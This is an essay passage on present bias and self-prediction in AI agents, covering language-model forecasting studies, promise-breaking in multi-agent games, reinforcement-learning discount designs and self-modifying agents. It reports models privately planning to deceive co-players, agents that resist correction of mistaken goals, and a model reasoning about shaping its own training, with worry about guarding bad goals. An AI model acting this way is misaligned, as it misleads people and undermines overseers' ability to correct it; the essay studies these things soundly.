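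This could be self-knowledge, but asking for a forecast may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues found that the forecasting question made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention more widely over the text. They suggest this produces a broader analysis, like the one the model would carry out if it reasoned at length. If so, the forecast is partly a better answer to the dilemma rather than a prediction of what the model would do.

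Blandfort and Pawar (2026) controlled for this in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user objected, break a policy or lie under pressure, then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The study covered nine sets of tests and twelve model set-ups from six companies. The table shows how well each source of information predicted which situations would produce more of the behaviour. A correlation of 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless.

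| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
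| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

More information improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not improve them more than asking it about AI in general. Models behave alike on some of these tests, so those tests can detect little self-knowledge. Even on the three tests where models differed most, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did, or better.

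Models also described themselves too favourably. Their estimates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Epley and Dunning's participants made the same kind of error. The newest and largest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, predicted their own behaviour no more accurately than the smaller ones.

Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved some of its forecasts, but it also changed the behaviour, so the forecasts partly described how the model behaved before retraining. Human forecasts that act as commitments cause a similar problem, although they move a person's behaviour towards the forecast, while retraining can move a model's behaviour away from it.

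Blandfort and Pawar's result is the more convincing of the two, because their control removes the self from the question and changes nothing else. Naphade and colleagues kept only ethical dilemmas on which models disagreed, so their dilemmas may still have brought out some self-knowledge that Blandfort and Pawar's tests missed. Neither study provides much evidence about repeated games, where a model has to predict a choice several rounds away.

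### Forecasts, plans and promises in games

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing test. It used a repeated trust game, in which a player receives $10 a round and decides how much to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and returns some of it. Llama 3.1 (in two sizes) and Gemma 2 played the sender in the role of a described person, against a partner that always returned $1, $3 or $5 if it had enough money.

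The researchers asked each model to forecast how much it would send in each of six rounds. In most cases, the forecasts were less accurate the further ahead the round was. Naivety could cause this, but so could ordinary uncertainty about more distant rounds. The study reports only the size of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the models overestimated their future patience, as they would under naive present bias. The models were also predicting how they would play a character, which may differ from how they would play as themselves.

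Another of their experiments shows that a model's forecasts can influence its behaviour. Before the game, the researchers asked each model how traits such as age would affect the amount people sent. Both Llama models followed their own answers more closely when given them to read. The correlation between answers and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2.

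Broken promises are easier to find in the literature than failed forecasts, and the two are easy to confuse. A model that promises to cooperate and then defects may have mispredicted itself, or it may have planned to defect all along. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases by recording a private plan, a public announcement and a final action in every round. Groups of five models played six games for ten rounds each. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

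In groups made up of a single model, players broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Where this rate was highest, players had already described the deviation in their private plans in more than 90% of cases, so they had predicted their own actions correctly and misled the other players.

GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice. When it broke an announcement, it had privately planned to do so only 4.5% of the time. In 27.9% of all cases, it announced its plan honestly and then did something else. This looks more like a failure of self-prediction, but the model saw everyone's announcements before it acted, and changing its plan is reasonable if others have said they will volunteer. The plan also only has to predict the current round, so this does not test long-range forecasting.

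Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, came closer to collecting a longer forecast. They had the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before round one, the model privately wrote down the strategy it meant to follow, and the researchers never showed it this text again. This is a good way to collect a forecast without turning it into a commitment, but their main results concern the messages the players sent each other. A model with neutral instructions broke 1.1% of its promises to cooperate, while one told to deceive broke 84%.

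A classifier that used the words in the deceptive model's written reasoning did no better than chance at predicting which promises the model would break, whereas one that used the model's internal activity separated the cases perfectly. The comparison included only 25 promises that the model had meant to keep, so the exact score may not replicate. Still, the result is a reason to ask a model for an explicit forecast rather than rely on its written reasoning.

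Some failures to follow a plan may have nothing to do with preferences. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples in which Mistral and Claude proposed cooperation in the next round and then defected. But in another exchange, Claude apparently misread the options, since it described both players' defection as cooperation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models often hold accurate beliefs about a game but still choose poor moves, partly because they favour certain option letters. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared in two-action games but returned in three-action games.

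### Testing a model five rounds ahead

A wrong forecast is evidence of some kind of naivety, but not necessarily about present bias. To test for naivety about present bias, the researcher has to ask the model in advance for its preferred action as well as its predicted one, as in the experiments with dull work. The following test is a proposal and does not come from a paper.

1. Describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that plays grim trigger, with a fixed chance of another round after round six. Explain that both sides will automatically cooperate in the first five rounds.
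2. Before round one, ask the model for the probability that it will cooperate in round six.
3. In a separate copy of the conversation, ask the model to choose its round-six move now and make that choice binding.
4. In a third copy, ask neither question. Go through the first five rounds and let the model choose its move in round six.
5. Repeat each step many times and compare the average forecast with how often the model cooperates.

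The copy of the model that makes the move has never seen the other copy's forecast, so the forecast cannot act as a commitment. Researchers cannot fully rule out this effect with people. The automatic rounds follow a history given to the model in advance, so an unexpected move by its partner cannot explain why its own move differs from the forecast.

The table gives some possible results, with invented percentages for cooperation in round six.

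| Binding choice in advance | Forecast | Actual move | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Naive present bias |
| 90% | 75% | 60% | Partly naive present bias |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | Sophisticated present bias |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | Wrong forecast without present bias |

A model that merely describes itself too favourably would produce the last row. In a study that recorded only forecasts and moves, that row would look the same as the first, with a forecast of 90% and a cooperation rate of 60%.

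One result in the first row would not be enough, so the researcher should repeat the test with forecasts one, three and five rounds ahead. Under β–δ discounting, the binding choices made in advance should all be similar, and the move should change when the round arrives. If cooperation instead falls steadily as the round approaches, the model may just be losing track of a long conversation. The researcher should also vary the temptation, because present bias changes the move only when the critical value lies between the model's β and 1.

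The researcher should also swap the labels of the two actions at random and check that the model interprets the payoffs correctly. Asking for the same forecast about AI agents in general, as Blandfort and Pawar did, would show whether the model's forecast about itself uses information specific to that model. A model could forecast its own round-six move perfectly just because most models make the same move.

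## Deciding which kind of player a trained agent resembles

A trained agent can mispredict its own behaviour without being present-biased, and a designer can build a present-biased agent that predicts itself perfectly. These agents cooperate, break agreements and recover from mistakes in different ways, so it would be misleading to call every agent that mispredicts itself "naive".

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might face. The agent's self-model is its prediction of its own future policy. A chatbot makes this prediction explicitly if someone asks what it will do in round six. Other agents make it only implicitly, in the formula they use to value the future, because the value of an action now depends on what the agent does next.

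Three questions, asked in this order, show which kind of player an agent resembles.

1. Do its preferences reverse as time passes? Compare what it wants done on a later date with what it wants when the date arrives, if it has learned nothing new in between.
2. Is its self-model wrong? Compare the actions it predicts, or silently assumes, with the actions it takes.
3. If the self-model is wrong, in which direction? A naive present-biased player expects to be more patient than she will be. An agent might expect to be less patient, or its error might have nothing to do with patience.

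The naive label fits fully only if the agent's preferences reverse and it overestimates its future patience. An exponential discounter with a wrong model of itself can mispredict its future play as the naive player does, but its preferences do not reverse.

Some work on artificial agents merges the question of whether an agent's preferences reverse with the question of whether it mispredicts its own actions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes time inconsistency as the result of bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. That is true of the naive student with the term paper, but the sophisticated student's preferences also reverse, even though she anticipates her actions correctly.

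The numbers below follow from the definitions unless the text attributes them to a paper.

### A naive and a sophisticated planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote both kinds of present-biased player as short computer programs. Their agents discount hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. The value of an action a at delay d is

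EU(a, d) = U(a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(a′, d + 1),

where U(a) is the immediate reward and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next. The naive agent works out a′ as if its next self would choose at delay d + 1, with the weights it uses today. The sophisticated agent works out a′ at delay 0, which is how its next self will really choose. The programs are otherwise identical.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees that she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

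Evans and colleagues wanted to infer people's preferences from such routes. In one case an agent ate doughnuts on two outings out of three, but their method still gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café. A method that ignored time inconsistency inferred that it preferred doughnuts. But a route usually has more than one possible explanation. Beth's detour could also come from someone who wanted noodles and didn't know the noodle shop was closed, and Alice's route could come from an agent that chooses partly at random. An observer who also had the agent's forecast could rule out more of these explanations.

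### A planner whose horizon moves forward

Many programs plan a fixed number of steps ahead, act, and then plan the same number of steps ahead again. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, showed that such a planner can end up with no reward. Their planner gives full weight to rewards in the current step and the next, and none to later ones. It can take a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer it waits. At every step it plans to take the larger reward at the next step, so it never takes one.

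In the first step, the planner prefers 2/3 in the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. In the next step, it can see the 3/4 available one step later, so it waits again. It always intends to take the reward one step later, so it never earns anything.

This looks like naive procrastination, but the planner underestimates its future patience. Its calculation stops after the next step, so it predicts that its next self will act as if there were no later rewards. But when it reaches that step, it will plan one step further ahead.

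In the running prisoner's dilemma, this error leads an agent to keep putting off defection instead of cooperation. Suppose a planner adds up its payoffs over three rounds without discounting and plays against a grim trigger program.

| Plan | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | 5, 1, 1 | 7 |
| Cooperate once, then defect | 3, 5, 1 | 9 |
| Cooperate throughout | 3, 3, 3 | 9 |
| Cooperate twice, then defect | 3, 3, 5 | 11 |

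The planner cooperates, intending to defect two rounds later. In the next round it makes the same calculation and again puts defection two rounds away, so it cooperates forever while always planning to defect. A planner that knew its horizon would move would also cooperate forever, so the naive planner's error changes only its prediction of its own future play.

The agent's play also depends on its partner. If two such planners play each other and each assumes that the other stops counting at the same round, they treat every three-round window as a game with a known last round. Both therefore defect immediately, as they predicted.

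Lattimore and Hutter also identify the designs that avoid reversals. An agent's preferences are consistent in every environment only if its later weights are a constant multiple of its earlier ones. If the weights depend only on distance from the present, only exponential discounting meets this condition, as Strotz had found. But a planner that counts every reward up to step 100 and none afterwards is also consistent, because its horizon is fixed at that step. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another consistent rule, under which an agent's effective horizon grows over time.

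Programs that play competitive games often use fixed-depth search. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare there, presumably because few such games reward endless waiting. They also prove that an agent loses little if its weights barely shift from one date to the next, so rounding errors do little harm. Sarver's finding that a tiny error in β̂ can cause a large loss is consistent with this, because with β = 0.5 the weights shift a great deal from one date to the next, however accurate β̂ is.

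### Valuing the best next action or the actual one

Two standard learning rules contain different self-models. Both keep an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth. After an action that brings a reward r, Q-learning moves its estimate for that action towards

r + γ × (Q of the best next action),

while a rule called SARSA moves it towards

r + γ × (Q of the next action the agent actually takes).

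Here γ is the discount factor, written δ elsewhere. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about a policy other than the one the agent follows. Its value estimates assume that every later action will be optimal. SARSA is on-policy, so its estimates reflect the future that the agent's own policy produces.

The two targets differ because learning agents usually experiment. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.6 plays the original prisoner's dilemma many times against grim trigger, and in one round out of ten it makes the move it thinks is worse. Q-learning settles on a value of 7.5 for cooperating, the same as for a player who never experiments. But a single experiment ends cooperation for the rest of the game, so the chance that cooperation survives six rounds is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and the agent's policy is really worth about 7.2.

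The agent here discounts exponentially, so its preferences never reverse. Its self-model is wrong because it leaves out the experiments. The closest human equivalent is a patient person who forgets that she makes mistakes. If cooperation ended, she would be wrong to blame weak will, and grim trigger would be a poor agreement for her however patient she was.

### Averaging several discount rates

Most reinforcement learning uses a single discount factor. An agent can instead learn a separate value for each of several factors and average them, and the average then discounts the future differently from any one of them. If it could average over every γ from 0 to 1, a reward t steps away would have a weight of

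∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t),

which is hyperbolic discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) brought the two ideas in its title together in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks estimate the values. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a recent contribution to the same area.

An agent needs only two discount factors to reproduce the present-biased player in the running example exactly. It averages values learned with γ = 0, which ignore the future, and values learned with γ = 0.6. The resulting weights on successive periods are 1, 0.3, 0.18 and 0.108, the same as for β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6. In the original game, cooperating is worth 3 with γ = 0 and 7.5 with γ = 0.6, while defecting is worth 5 and 6.5. The averages are 5.25 for cooperating and 5.75 for defecting, so the agent defects.

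Whether this agent is naive or sophisticated depends on its learning rule. In the earlier agreement on penance, for example, an offender gets 0 in the round when she does penance and 1 in each round she puts it off.

| Action now | Value with γ = 0 | Value with γ = 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the penance | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Put it off, if the agent will do it next round | 1 | 3.7 | 2.35 |
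| Put it off, if the agent will always put it off | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

If the agent learns its far-sighted values off-policy, it calculates them as if it will follow the best plan for γ = 0.6 from the next round on. That plan includes doing the penance at once. The agent compares 2.25 with 2.35 and puts the penance off, and it does the same in every later round, so cooperation never returns. This is exactly how a naive player with β̂ = 1 behaves.

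If it learns them on-policy, a habit of delay lowers the value of delaying to 1.75, so the agent starts doing the penance. Once it does so reliably, the value of delaying returns to 2.35 and delay becomes attractive again. An agent that adjusts gradually tends towards doing the penance with probability 2/3 in each round, since both actions are then worth 2.25. The delay then averages half a round. This agent resembles the sophisticated player, although it has to learn from experience what she can work out by reasoning.

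The number of rounds matters too. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) proves that in a problem with a last period, a naive agent that repeatedly observes its own strategy and revises it becomes sophisticated after a finite number of revisions. The student with the term paper needs two. She first sees that she always waits until the deadline, so she decides to write in period 1, or in period 2 if she hasn't written it by then. She then sees that she would write in period 2, so she decides to wait in period 1. Waiting in period 1 and writing in period 2 is the sophisticated strategy, and further revisions don't change it. The penance has no last period, so an agent that revised its whole strategy at once would keep switching between always doing it and never doing it.

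### Retraining after the forecast

An agent's forecast can also be correct for its current policy but turn out wrong because the policy later changes. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially with δ = 0.6 and predicts before round one that it will cooperate with a grim-trigger program in round six. After round five, its developers retrain it, which lowers its δ to 0.4. This is below the critical value of 0.5, so the agent defects.

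In the three-copy test proposed earlier for language models, this agent would give the same results as a naive present-biased one. It would commit itself to cooperation, predict cooperation and then defect. We can tell the two apart by asking the agent, after it defects, to make a binding choice for a round several rounds ahead in a new game. A present-biased agent will again choose to cooperate, because the temptation is distant, while the retrained agent will choose to defect however far ahead the round is.

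Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed agents whose actions can change their own future policies. They use exponential discounting and compare different ways of valuing an action. For what they call an "ignorant" agent, the value is

expected utility now + γ × (later value if the present policy continues).

For a "realistic" agent, it is

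expected utility now + γ × (later value under the policy that will then be in force).

The ignorant agent and the realistic agent both judge the future by their present utility function. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing its policy and keeping it, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will never choose a change that makes it act worse by its original standards.

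For example, suppose the agent with δ = 0.6 can get an extra 0.1 now by accepting a change that lowers its δ to 0.4 from the next round. An ignorant agent expects to go on cooperating, so it values accepting at 7.6 and refusing at 7.5. It accepts, cooperates once and then defects, which is worth only 7.0 when discounted at its original δ. A realistic agent foresees the defection and refuses.

Like a naive player, the ignorant agent wrongly assumes that its future self will share its present standards. But its preferences are consistent until something outside its calculation changes them. The realistic agent also has a drawback, because it will resist correction if its developers gave it the wrong goal.

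*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion, that an agent which judges changes by its present values will not choose to alter its discounting. A sophisticated agent with β = 0.5 would be an exception if it owed a penance. It would want to set its successor's β to 1, because a patient successor would do the penance next round, and that is worth 2.35 instead of 2.25. A naive agent would see no need for the change, since it believes its successor will be patient anyway.

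### Agents that learn to predict themselves

More recent theory gives agents an explicit model of themselves that they can correct. Much of it starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and plans perfectly. In 2023 Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which also keeps a set of hypotheses about its own policy. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI updates these hypotheses according to how well each one predicts its actions, then uses the updated hypotheses instead of searching exhaustively through future plans.

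Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by treating the agent as part of the world it is learning about. Their agent has one predictive model, ρ, for its own actions and for everything else. In the simplest version, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) = expected [(1 − γ) × reward + γ × V],

where V is the value of letting ρ predict all later actions and events. As with SARSA, V assumes the behaviour the agent expects of itself and not the best possible behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues note that this is usually easier to estimate. The model can also learn that the agent keeps improving, so V can allow for a future policy that is better than the present one.

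These agents discount exponentially, so their preferences don't reverse, but their self-models can be wrong at first. Their predictions become accurate if their initial beliefs give some weight to the world as it is, including their own policies. This condition is called a grain of truth. The naive player in Kwon's argument about common priors fails it because she rules out being present-biased.

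The condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the beliefs. If a designer adds the agent's policy to the list of possibilities, the agent's beliefs change, and its policy may then change too. The penance example is circular in the same way, since an agent that expects to do the penance puts it off. The agent's behaviour matches its self-model only if the self-model gives the penance a probability of 2/3. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable sets of beliefs exist for their agents, using idealised mathematical devices that no real computer could run in full. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the value of its actions directly, without planning, and has the same problem.

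An accurate self-model doesn't guarantee cooperation. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.6 has a partner of the same kind who is cooperating today. The agent believes that if it cooperates now, both will cooperate forever with probability p. Otherwise, it expects both to defect from the next round on. Defecting gains it 2 now but loses it an expected 3p later, so it cooperates only if p is at least 2/3. An agent that starts with p = 0.5 therefore defects, and its partner defects from the next round on. The agent's forecasts soon become accurate, but the two keep defecting even though they are patient enough to sustain cooperation.

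On the other hand, these agents have a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on patience. Because one model covers the agent and everyone else, the agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. If it plays a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both payoffs arrive immediately, so β and β̂ make no difference. This argument works only if the agent accepts its own choice as evidence about the copy's. An agent that counts only what its choice causes will still defect, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does.

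The same reasoning might help an agent cooperate with its own later selves, although Meulemans and colleagues don't apply it to present bias. If an agent with β = 0.5 took one delay as proof that it would always delay, it would value doing the penance now at 2.25 and delaying at 1.75, so it would do the penance now.

### A language model that considers its own training

Language models sometimes reason about their future policies without any such design. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports examples found by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. While reading transcripts of standard tests, the researchers noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later versions of itself. For instance, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action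 and make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to prompt this, and those tests did not mention training. They call it update-aware reasoning, and their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about how to earn rewards during training.

A model that reasons like this is closer to the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues than to the ignorant one. It also has a motive for resisting temptation that players with fixed preferences lack, because defecting now could turn it into an agent that defects more often. Højmark and Newman worry more that a model could use the same ability to protect bad goals from change by behaving well during training, although GLM-5.3 seemed to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended.

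The examples show that GLM-5.3 sometimes makes such forecasts, but not that the forecasts are right. OpenAI describes how a model could correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the test rewards obedience. It would then mispredict what training will do to it, for reasons unrelated to patience. The transcripts also don't show whether GLM-5.3's preferences reverse as a date approaches. Update-aware reasoning alone therefore doesn't make GLM-5.3 naive or sophisticated.

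### The case against the analogy

One objection is that a discount factor used in training isn't a preference of the trained agent. Developers choose γ as part of a learning rule, and the finished policy may not reflect it. A language model that cooperates less as a round approaches may be copying human writing. A researcher who asks whether its preferences reverse would first have to show that it has stable preferences over dated payoffs.

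Implicit self-models raise a similar doubt. Q-learning assumes that later actions will be optimal, but only as a term in a formula. The agent doesn't believe this, so a failed forecast can't surprise it or make it wonder whether it is present-biased. The earlier accounts of how players explain their own defections therefore don't apply to it. Even a model that states a forecast may not use it. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes whether a model can explain an action's consequences from whether that knowledge affects what it does.

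It is also unclear what counts as a future self. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in their framework, a Q-learning agent never modifies its policy. It follows one rule for responding to everything that has happened, including what it has learned. On this description, the agent has no new policy to mispredict. A retrained language model is harder to describe this way, since the change comes from outside and copies of the old version may still be running. Its forecast of its own play may be more like a person's prediction about a successor in the same job than like a resolution.

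These objections are good reasons not to attribute β and β̂ to an agent just because it broke a promise. They matter less for predicting whether cooperation will last, because comparing today's gain with later losses requires only the agent's present choice rule and the future behaviour that rule assumes. In the two-rate agent, both are visible in the code, and switching between on-policy and off-policy learning determines whether cooperation returns. The analogy is exact for that agent, and the table gives the nearest match for the other designs.

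| Design | Do its preferences reverse? | Self-model | Closest kind of player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a moving horizon | Yes | Expects to look less far ahead than it will | Inconsistent player who underestimates her future patience |
| Planner with a fixed final date | No | Correct | Patient player until that date |
| Q-learning with experiments | No | Expects always to take the best action | Exponential discounter who forgets her own mistakes |
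| SARSA | No | Learns the policy it follows | Exponential discounter who knows her habits |
| Several discount rates, off-policy | Yes | Expects to act on its far-sighted values | Naive player |
| Several discount rates, on-policy | Yes | Learns the policy it follows | Sophisticated player, after enough experience |
| Agent that ignores its retraining | Only when retraining changes them | Expects its present policy to continue | Exponential discounter whose tastes change unexpectedly |
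| Agent that foresees its retraining | Only if it cannot prevent the change | Predicts its new policy | Exponential discounter who guards against a change of tastes |
| Embedded agent with a grain of truth | No | Wrong at first, then accurate | Exponential discounter who learns about herself |
| Language model with update-aware reasoning | Unknown | Sometimes explicit, of unknown accuracy | Undetermined |
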